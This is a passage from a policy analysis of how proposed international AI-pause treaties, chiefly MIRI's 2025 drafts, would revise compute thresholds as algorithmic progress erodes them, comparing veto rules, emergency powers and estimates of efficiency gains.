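The second reading is probably right. A veto is normally a power to stop something that would otherwise happen, and Scher and colleagues comment that the technical body can make rapid decisions, subject to a veto. But a government that disliked a cut could still cite the word "proposes" to argue against this reading. Under Article XI, the dispute would go to the Council, which couldn't rule against that government without its consent.

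A later edit to the draft slightly strengthens the second reading. The numbers were originally in Article IV. In a revised text, MIRI places them among the definitions in Article II, and Article IV refers only to a "Strict Threshold" and a "Monitored Threshold". A new number therefore looks more like an updated definition, which the technical body may issue, and less like a change to what the parties promised.

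Article III also sets no deadline for a veto. If the technical body lowered the cap in January, a government could wait until June and then veto the reduction, perhaps to gain something in an unrelated negotiation. A deadline of, for example, two weeks would prevent this. It would also make reductions last, because reversing one after the deadline would be a new change that the other government could veto.

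| Route | Who starts it | If one government stays silent | If one government objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision, if changes stand unless vetoed | Technical body | New number stands | Old number stays |
| Ordinary revision, if changes are only proposals | Technical body | Old number stays | Old number stays |
| Emergency change | Director-General | New number lapses after 30 days | New number lapses after 30 days |
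| Amendment | Council, or another state by recommendation | No change | No change |

### After the thirty days

The Director-General can still change a threshold immediately for thirty days, as in the September draft, but both governments must now approve the change for it to last longer. If neither government responds, an emergency cut expires, though an ordinary cut might remain in force. A Director-General who wanted a lasting cut should therefore issue an emergency order and begin an ordinary revision on the same day, which Article III doesn't forbid.

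It is less clear whether a government could veto an emergency cut on its first day. Each Council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but Article III provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". The thirty-day rule should prevail because it is more specific, and because an emergency power that either government could cancel immediately would be useless when they disagreed.

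The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus to a four-year term. A government that wanted no revisions could therefore reject every candidate, and Article III provides for no deputy who could propose changes or issue emergency orders while the office is vacant.

Once appointed, though, a Director-General needs the support of only one government to stay in office, since recall presumably takes consensus too. As in the September draft, no rule prevents the Director-General from reissuing an emergency order after it lapses. A Director-General with American support could reissue a cut every thirty days over China's objections, and China couldn't stop this by vetoing the extension. China would surely call this an abuse, and it could leave the agreement on twelve months' notice. A real treaty would need a rule on reissuing orders, because without one the veto would be much weaker than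 it looks.

### What consensus protects

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule for amendments makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". This is true when the pressure arises within one country. If an American president wanted to raise the cap to 10^25 FLOP during a recession, China could refuse. Under the September draft, other council members could have outvoted China.

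The rule protects the cap much less against pressure that both governments feel. Both have large AI companies and want economic growth and stronger armed forces, and both might come to fear a secret project in a third country. If the two agreed to raise the cap to 10^26, no other state could stop them, whereas the September draft would normally have required between six and eight governments to agree.

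The claim also doesn't account for the fact that a cap can become looser while its number stays the same. A government that wants looser rules can veto each cut and wait. At the threefold yearly rate, the cap would become 27 times looser in the three years between review conferences.

Requiring both American and Chinese consent for revisions is a particular problem for compute thresholds, as one of the draft's own precedents shows. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Changes to a limit like that can require mutual consent for decades, because the destructive power of a kiloton stays the same. But as algorithms improve, 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model.

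The parties could keep the veto for increases and let a cut to the threshold stand unless both the United States and China reject it. This would serve the draft's purpose better than the present rule. But either government could then be bound by a cut it had opposed, which might keep it from joining. An expiry date for contested cuts might make the rule acceptable, and would also have helped the September draft.

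Because the cap starts low, a veto on lowering it would do less harm at first. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. The next lowest ban listed in *How to Catch a GPU* is 10^25, and at the threefold annual rate, MIRI's cap would take about two years to become as loose as a 10^25 cap is at the start. This gives the parties some time to settle a disagreement, although a strict cap also gives companies more reason to lobby against it.

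### Inspectors can refuse what the Council won't ban

The United States or China could enforce a lower cap without the other's agreement by refusing to approve training runs. Under Article IV, every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and the article doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. If China vetoed a permanent cut to 3 × 10^23, American inspectors could stop approving runs above that level in China, the United States or any other member state. The effective cap would be the lower of the levels the two governments would accept.

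This largely answers the worry that either government can block a reduction, but it is crude. China could retaliate by refusing every American run, which would hurt medical researchers in both countries over a dispute unrelated to their work. Either government could also withhold approval to gain leverage in a trade negotiation.

The veto does the most harm at the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors have no authority over runs below it. Once better methods let such runs match what took 10^24 FLOP at signing, governments could bring them under inspection only by lowering the threshold, which either the United States or China could veto.

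The draft also removes an oddity of the September text, under which exempting one project could require more votes than raising the limit for everyone. The technical body may now allow a run above 10^24 FLOP for medical technology, for example, if the Director-General considers it safe and neither the United States nor China vetoes it. Either government can also veto a general increase in the limit.

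### The list of approved techniques

The November draft adds a second control, which the parties can revise without changing the FLOP limit. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body keeps. Inspectors check the training code against this list. The methods covered include a model's basic design, the way its developers select data, and the algorithms that adjust its parameters.

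Suppose researchers discover a method that cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of ten. If the FLOP cap were the only control, a run at 10^24 FLOP could immediately achieve what had previously taken 10^25. With the list, developers in the inspected range couldn't use the method until the technical body approved it. If the Council were deadlocked, the method would stay off the list. This is an advantage over the FLOP cap, which becomes looser in effect when the parties can't agree to lower it.

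Removing a technique from the approved list can tighten the limit as much as lowering the number would. If developers lost a technique that saves as much compute as the transformer, an estimated 7.2-fold, they could do only as much with 10^24 FLOP as they previously could with about 1.4 × 10^23. But either government could veto the removal, so a mistaken approval would be hard to correct. The technical body would do well to start with a short list.

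The draft contains no initial list and no deadline for making one. On a plain reading, developers couldn't lawfully start any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP until the technical body had approved some techniques. A government that wanted to stop all such training could veto the first list.

The list has gaps, too. It doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could use the new tenfold method in an uninspected run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP and match a model that once took 9 × 10^22. It also leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that running models with more computation may already be weakening the link between training computation and ability.

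The emergency power doesn't mention the list either. If a listed technique turned out to be dangerous, the Director-General would have to lower the FLOP limit for everyone, or the technical body could pause all runs that used the technique. Either government could veto the pause.

### When to lift the restrictions

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

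- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist on the misuse and spread of AI.
- A globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

World leaders might add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. All of these are in the paper's main text, not in the articles, so they wouldn't bind the Council. An appendix describes a stage in which the world works on these problems and a later stage in which it builds superintelligence safely, but it gives no test for moving from the first to the second.

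Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds problems with each condition of this kind. Governments may not accept an expert consensus, because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts. They could judge misuse controls by counting harmful incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose. A low count would also be weak evidence that more powerful models are safe. And if a global project needed a particular state's participation, that state could keep the restrictions in place by staying out.

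Like MIRI's draft, the earlier arms control and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, set no specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most of their exit clauses deal only with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke would give an agreement a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limit. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Unlike the November draft, the deadline would force governments to work on the conditions.

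But the two plans have opposite defaults. Under MIRI's draft, the cap stays if the parties can't agree, while under Finke's plan it ends unless they agree to extend it. If extension needed everyone's consent, one government could end the cap by refusing. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of states might be enough to move to the next phase. Finke also concedes that developers who expected the agreement to end could spend its last months preparing to train larger models. MIRI's default seems safer for a treaty meant to prevent human extinction.

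After the paper appeared, some AI safety researchers also objected that MIRI's draft never explains how the halt would end. They preferred a controlled slowdown, in which developers keep building more capable models under supervision. A defender of the draft replied that it creates a governing body with the power to change the rules. That body could judge safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe, once developers could present credible ones. The defender argued that anything more specific would be guesswork now, and that the people in charge at the time would know more.

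One of the critics answered that a body that approved development on this basis would be imposing much the same slowdown the critics wanted. This critic's main objection was that the draft would hold back the safety research needed to produce the evidence. The critic also thought delay was risky because such regimes had often broken down in war games. Another participant thought researchers who needed more computation could apply to the body for it.

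The draft permits carve-outs for safety evaluations, including those above 10^24 FLOP, so researchers could lawfully gather evidence that the Prohibition Treaty would keep out of reach. A defender of the draft could also fairly say that nobody can write a good technical test today. But the United States and China would judge the evidence, each with a veto, and no article obliges them to consider a safety case or give reasons for rejecting one. The draft could fix this without predicting the science by specifying who must assess a safety case, how soon, and whether the assessment becomes public.

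Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether people can safely use AI systems more capable than today's to do alignment research. If they can, a long halt at 10^24 FLOP delays the research needed to end it, and the agreement might collapse in the meantime. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can, because they expect early human-level systems to be either unable to solve the hard problems quickly or too unreliable to trust with them. If they are right, raising the cap early would increase the danger and produce little useful research.

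### Later versions and a rival plan

MIRI has kept the revision rule, describing the same thresholds, thirty-day emergency power and vetoes in May 2026. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 also keeps the two-member Council and the 10^24 cap, but it omits the appendices and refers readers to the full paper for the articles. At the threefold rate, the cap had become about twice as loose in the eight months since the first version. Scher and colleagues had warned that models trained at the cap might be much more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

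The conference version adds a reference to a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of such a ban. The signatories want the ban lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but the draft gives the public no role in that decision.

The main rival plan of 2026 is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project wrote it to show what it thinks governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries.

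Evidence about progress would be far more public under Plan A than under MIRI's draft. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train the most advanced models would have to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main mechanism for deciding the regime's rules. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body gives everything it learns to both governments but keeps the details of its model tests secret by default. A government could therefore veto a cut without the public seeing the evidence for it. Publication would make such a veto harder to defend. It would also give efficient training methods to developers outside the deal, so any fixed FLOP limit would go out of date faster.

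If the deal broke down, Plan A would also let each side destroy computing capacity that the other had built since the deal. Each could hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or the two could build their data centres in third countries. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches as an optional safeguard against withdrawal but leave them out of their draft treaty's articles. The switches would give a government some leverage over a rival that vetoed a necessary cut to the cap. But disabling another country's data centres is much more serious than refusing to approve a training run, and few governments would believe the threat in a dispute over whether the cap should be 10^24 or 3 × 10^23.

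## The same three cases under every draft, at the pace of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Cutting a cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP offsets about a year of algorithmic progress if methods improve threefold a year. That rate is for language models from 2012 to 2023. Several estimates covering later models are much higher. At a tenfold rate, the same cut would offset only about six months.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date now

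Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then treated a model's ability C as

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is the training computation and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models from one family, built in much the same way, show how much ability extra computation buys, which gives k. Any remaining rise in ability over time counts as progress in b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

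Their main estimate is a sixfold fall each year, with a range of 2 to 50. This estimate is very sensitive to errors in k, because k is in the exponent. If the true k were half the fitted value, the rate would be 36-fold, and if it were twice the fitted value, about 2.4-fold. The fit relies on only 12 models, all versions of Meta's Llama.

Scher, who led the November 2025 draft, has since given up the threefold rate that the draft relies on. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher measured how quickly the least computation needed to reach a given test score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one took about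 a tenth of the computation and did better.

One reader of the full post thought the method unreliable because results for single score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The reader also said that developers increasingly prepare their models for the tests, but still considered threefold too low. The reader predicted that the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher predicted 20-fold, so they disagreed less than their argument suggested.

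Anson Ho, who led both the threefold and sixfold estimates, now guesses tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho doesn't put much trust in any single number. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, especially after pre-training. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this assumption could have overstated growth by a factor of up to nine.

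Other approaches give lower figures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the figure at about 3.5-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models instead of training them and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, finds about threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the 90% interval for that figure at 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

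| Estimate | Period or evidence | Yearly rate | Range | Loosening in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 9% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | Task length against computation in two model families | 3.5 | not given | 11% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6 | 2 to 50 | 16% |
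| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment, all training included | 10 | 2 to 50 | 21% |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least computation per test score, 2023 to 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | 28% |

A technical body that relied on official summaries might still use the old rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study.

A treaty could slow the drift by stopping training runs from growing. The largest gains Gundlach and colleagues found depend on the size of the run, and Epoch AI translates their results into a gain of only 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that measured progress would have been much smaller if developers had not kept using more computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which AI abilities eventually stop rising once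 computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become. It adds that researchers who couldn't use more computation might develop methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

Drift may also be fast at first. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better training data, and notes that abilities rose over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation. Models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP also already exist, and developers could use them for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. In one early example, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's ability with 3% of its training computation. A tenfold rate therefore seems a reasonable guess for a treaty's first year or two. Threefold or less may be right later, when developers have gained what they can from distilling the large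 models.

### Why growing task lengths don't give the rate

The best-known recent measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the rise in ability on their own scale corresponds to task length doubling every four or five months, or growing roughly five- to eightfold a year. That is close to their sixfold estimate for training efficiency, which is a different quantity.

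METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Most of the tasks involve software. The definition doesn't include training computation, so a model's horizon can grow because its developer found better methods, spent five times as much on training or let the model work longer on each task. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that if computation grew half as fast, horizons would too. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would therefore break the trend METR measured.

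A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

Negotiators might still want to test ability by task length instead of PauseAI's exam score, but the measured lengths are less certain than their growth trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A treaty that banned models with a horizon above 8 hours could in effect ban models above 3.5 hours, or only those above 18.

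METR has also looked for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and found its models improving at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. This too is a measure of ability, not training efficiency. If training efficiency also doubled its pace, the effect on a cap would be severe because the gains compound. A threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and a tenfold gain would become a hundredfold.

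### Three cases

The drafts differ most clearly when the same events happen under each of them.

- **Steady drift.** At the threefold rate, a limit loosens by 9% in thirty days, threefold between yearly reviews and 27-fold in three years. At the tenfold rate, the figures are 21%, tenfold and 1,000-fold.
- **A sudden gain.** Researchers publish a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, the estimated effect of the transformer. This equals 1.8 years of drift at the threefold rate, or about ten months at the tenfold rate.
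- **A request for a higher limit.** Developers present evidence that safety methods have improved and ask for ten times as much computation.

| Draft | Steady drift | Sudden gain | Request for a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAISC | No known procedure | No known procedure | No known procedure, but the joint laboratory may already train up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Prohibition Treaty | Yearly talks without a clear power to decide, until the parties create an agency | No emergency change | The future agency may lift the moratorium on "compelling evidence" |
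| *A Narrow Path* (summary) | No revision rule, so national regulators would act separately | The same | No rule, and conflicts with the 20-year aim |
| PauseAI proposal | FLOP limit stays, ability test tightens | Ability test applies if someone foresees the result | Training above the limit only if safety "can be guaranteed" |
| Framework convention | Commission reassesses risk, council may have to approve | The same, with no emergency procedure | The same, since safer methods can raise the FLOP figure |
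| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Institutes lower the threshold if they can agree | The same | Institutes raise it if they can agree |
| September 2025 draft | Director-General proposes, council majority approves | Immediate cut, lapses after 30 days without a majority | Director-General proposes, council majority approves |
| November 2025 draft | Technical body's cut probably stands unless the US or China vetoes it | Immediate cut, lapses after 30 days unless both agree | Either government can refuse |

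The emergency powers in the two MIRI drafts do little about steady drift. The Director-General may act alone only when inaction poses a security risk, and a single month's drift of 9% or 21% would not obviously meet that test. After a year without a cut, the cap would be three or ten times looser at those rates, but the Director-General would have to explain why the matter had become urgent now. Cuts to offset drift therefore have to go through the ordinary procedure, where a majority of the council can block them under the September draft and a single government can under the November draft.

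The emergency power is meant for sudden gains. With the new method, a run of 10^24 FLOP would do what once took 7.2 × 10^24. The latter figure is more than the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-R1 or the 5 × 10^24 used for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier in late 2025. To restore the original strictness, the Director-General would have to cut the cap to about 1.4 × 10^23. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100 chips to about two. Companies usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so every such server would need monitoring.

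The technical body would first have to recognise the gain. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to transformers, far above the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Nobody has tested that extrapolation directly. But if gains do grow with scale, a technical body that tested a new method in small experiments would underestimate the method's gain in a run near the cap.

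Such jumps still happen. In 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. An analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. A treaty that lasted for decades would probably have to deal with several gains of this size.

The voting rule may matter less than it seems for a request to raise the limit, because a council that refused the request but then failed to agree on any cuts would only delay the developers, by one year at the tenfold rate or a little over two years at the threefold rate.

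The safety evidence also goes out of date. Suppose the council raises the cap to 10^25 because developers have shown that models of that size, built with current methods, are safe. A year later, at the tenfold rate, the same cap would allow models as capable as the earlier methods could have produced with 10^26, and nobody would have shown that those models are safe. Only the framework convention deals with this directly, because it defines its tiers by risk and has the commission keep its assessments current. Under the other drafts, the parties could limit an increase to named methods or give it an expiry date.

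### How often to revise

Heim and Koessler advise re-examining a threshold at least every couple of months, whereas the Prohibition Treaty's meetings are yearly. In two months, a limit loosens by 20% at the threefold rate, 47% at the tenfold rate, and about 100% at Scher's upper figure of 60-fold.

Re-examining the limit that often is sensible, but the technical body couldn't measure what had changed in the meantime. To offset two months of progress, it would have to cut the limit by 11% if methods improved twofold a year and by 48% if they improved fiftyfold. Both rates are within Epoch AI's range, and two months of new models would hardly narrow that range. The body would have to assume a rate and correct it later, perhaps once a year, when it had better evidence. If it had assumed threefold and the true rate was tenfold, the limit would be 3.3 times too high by the end of the year.

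Frequent votes burden a large conference, but they may help a small council that decides by consensus. A proposal that fails in March can return in May, adjusted for two more months of drift, so the council can still make up for one refusal. This helps only if governments refuse for temporary reasons, such as an election, because a government that wanted a looser cap on principle would refuse at all six votes each year.

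### Banning research so that the number can stay

The November 2025 draft restricts the research that makes thresholds go out of date, to reduce the need to revise them. Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that abilities grow through both more computation and better algorithms, so a treaty that limited only one would still let abilities grow through the other. If the threefold trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

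They have two further reasons. A major invention could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would at least show that the agreement was weakening. And AI built on different principles from today's might need so little computation that no plausible cap would help. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

A ban that worked would make slow revision less harmful, as would PauseAI's limits on publication. If it reduced the yearly rate from 10 times to 1.5 times, a fixed cap would become 3.4 times looser in three years instead of 1,000 times, and even revision under the consensus rule would probably be fast enough.

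Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check the code of permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. Barnett thinks this could fail because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states that won't show inspectors their military data centres may also hide research programmes.

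Automated research is a greater difficulty. Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers become far less effective if AI systems can do the work, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer distant. The November draft lets people keep using existing models, and a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before models could do this research. A treaty signed in 2027 might come too late for that, and might need to restrict what people ask their models to do, which is much harder to check than the size of a training run.

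It is also unclear how much of the data production business a ban could cover. The definitions in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (September 2025) include data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. This is wise if Epoch AI is right that better data explains most of the recent progress. But much of that work is paying people to write examples and build practice tasks. Surge AI, one company in this business, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025. Regulators would have to decide when a large order for training examples counts as forbidden research.

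Those boundaries would also need revising as methods changed, and the September draft's emergency power allows the Director-General to revise them. The ban reduces how often the parties must change the compute threshold, but it gives them the boundaries to disagree about as well, and the boundary of a field of research is harder to define than a number.

### Computation spent when a model runs

Sara Hooker objects to compute thresholds partly because training FLOP leave out the computation a model uses when it runs. This objection has become stronger since reasoning models appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their methods as improving abilities after training, while earlier progress depended mostly on larger training runs and more data.

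Developers can make up for less computation in training by using more when the model runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computation in training cuts the computation needed to run the model by a factor of about ten. If the exchange works equally well in reverse, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP of training could match a model trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP by using about ten times as much computation on each answer. This probably doesn't work for every task, since a weak model can't solve some problems however much computation it uses. Where it does work, it could undo the effect of a lower threshold that the parties had taken months to agree on.

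Scher and colleagues acknowledge this shift but say their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, and that under a stricter plan people would lose the use of existing models. Barnett adds that if dangerous abilities required a lot of computation when a model runs, they might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

Scher defends the 60-fold estimate differently, arguing that running a model costs so little that the expense hardly matters for catastrophic risk. Scher cites a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critical reader of that post replied that costs do matter for harder tasks at the edge of what models can do today.

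Barnett's and Scher's points can both be true, but of different tasks. If a dangerous task takes little compute, a cluster below the monitoring limit can do it, and monitoring large clusters doesn't help. If it takes a lot, the compute used to run the model matters, and a limit that counts only training compute misses part of the danger. The drafters' best defence is that their cap is low. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP today may be too weak to do catastrophic harm even when it runs for a long time, but this becomes less certain each year the cap stays the same.

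The parties could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, and under the September draft the Director-General can also do so in an emergency. But because a few chips can run even a frontier model, the limit might have to fall to a handful. Barnett thinks containment on that scale may be too difficult and would much rather prevent dangerous models from being trained.

### What the drafts leave open

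A new threshold affects training runs, models and computers that were legal under the old one. The drafts contain little about this, and in most of them the gap would cause problems the first time a threshold was lowered.

Training already under way is the most immediate example, since even the September draft has no rule for runs that were lawful when they began. Exempting them would be fairer, but it would encourage developers to start large runs whenever they heard that the cap was likely to be cut. With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 12 days at the speed the draft's commentary assumes, so it could end before a council had finished discussing the cut. The September draft at least requires governments to report runs before they start, so the agency would know which ones to exempt. However, a run also counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, and the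 draft has no rule on whether that approval survives a lower cap.

A lower threshold doesn't apply to models that developers have already trained unless the treaty bans possession, and even the Prohibition Treaty's ban would be very hard to enforce. A leading downloadable model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett thinks a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. A late cut is therefore much worse than an early one, because the parties can undo a mistaken cut by raising the threshold again but can't take back the models that developers trained while a necessary cut was delayed.

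Chip owners also need time to comply. The September draft gives governments 120 days after the treaty enters into force to move all clusters above the limit into declared facilities, but it sets no such period for later changes. If the Director-General halved the cluster limit in an emergency, owners of newly covered clusters would be in breach at once. If they got the original 120 days, the order would lapse three months before their deadline unless the council extended it. Without a separate rule on timing, an emergency change to the cluster limit is therefore either unfair or almost useless.

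None of the drafts gives developers a clear way to challenge a new threshold, and the appeal in the September draft covers only slow reviews of individual training runs. A company that thought the technical body had misread the evidence would have to persuade its government to take up the matter, and a small country's government might have no seat on the council. An appeal shouldn't suspend an emergency cut to the threshold, since a developer could finish the run while waiting for a decision, but it could still force the technical body to give its reasons.

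The drafts are also vague about how much evidence a revision needs. A technical body that wanted to offset one year of progress could use Epoch AI's range to justify a cap as high as 5 × 10^23 or as low as 2 × 10^22, a 25-fold difference based on the same research. The framework convention would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. The Prohibition Treaty requires compelling evidence to lift the moratorium but no particular evidence to adjust it. The two MIRI drafts rely on the Director-General's judgment and the council's vote.

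Much of the best evidence may be secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A technical body would face a worse version of this problem, because proof that a new method saves computation often reveals how to use it. The body could show the evidence to governments in confidence, but that would give them the method.

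Finally, the parties can effectively change a limit without voting on its value, by changing how they count operations. The Prohibition Treaty counts 32-bit operations, while the two 2025 drafts count 16-bit equivalents or total operations, whichever is higher. All three set the cap at 10^24. If equivalence is proportional to the number of bits, as in the September draft's formula for chip performance, a run of 10^24 32-bit operations would be exactly at the Prohibition Treaty's limit but at twice the limit in the 2025 drafts.

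Conversely, if the parties dropped the words "whichever is higher" and counted only 16-bit equivalents, each 8-bit operation would count as half an operation. Developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic could then do twice as much under the same cap, which is as large a change as seven or eight months of drift at the threefold rate. A delegation could present this as a technical correction, and a council that would reject a cap of 2 × 10^24 might accept it.

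The September draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. On a plain reading, the total for a distilled student model therefore excludes the computation used to train its teacher and the computation the teacher used to write training examples. A student trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be legal even if its teacher had taken 10^26. If the parties decided to count the teacher's computation too, the student's total would be about a hundred times the limit. The Director-General couldn't use the emergency power to make that change, because that power covers the thresholds but not the definition of FLOP or of a training run.
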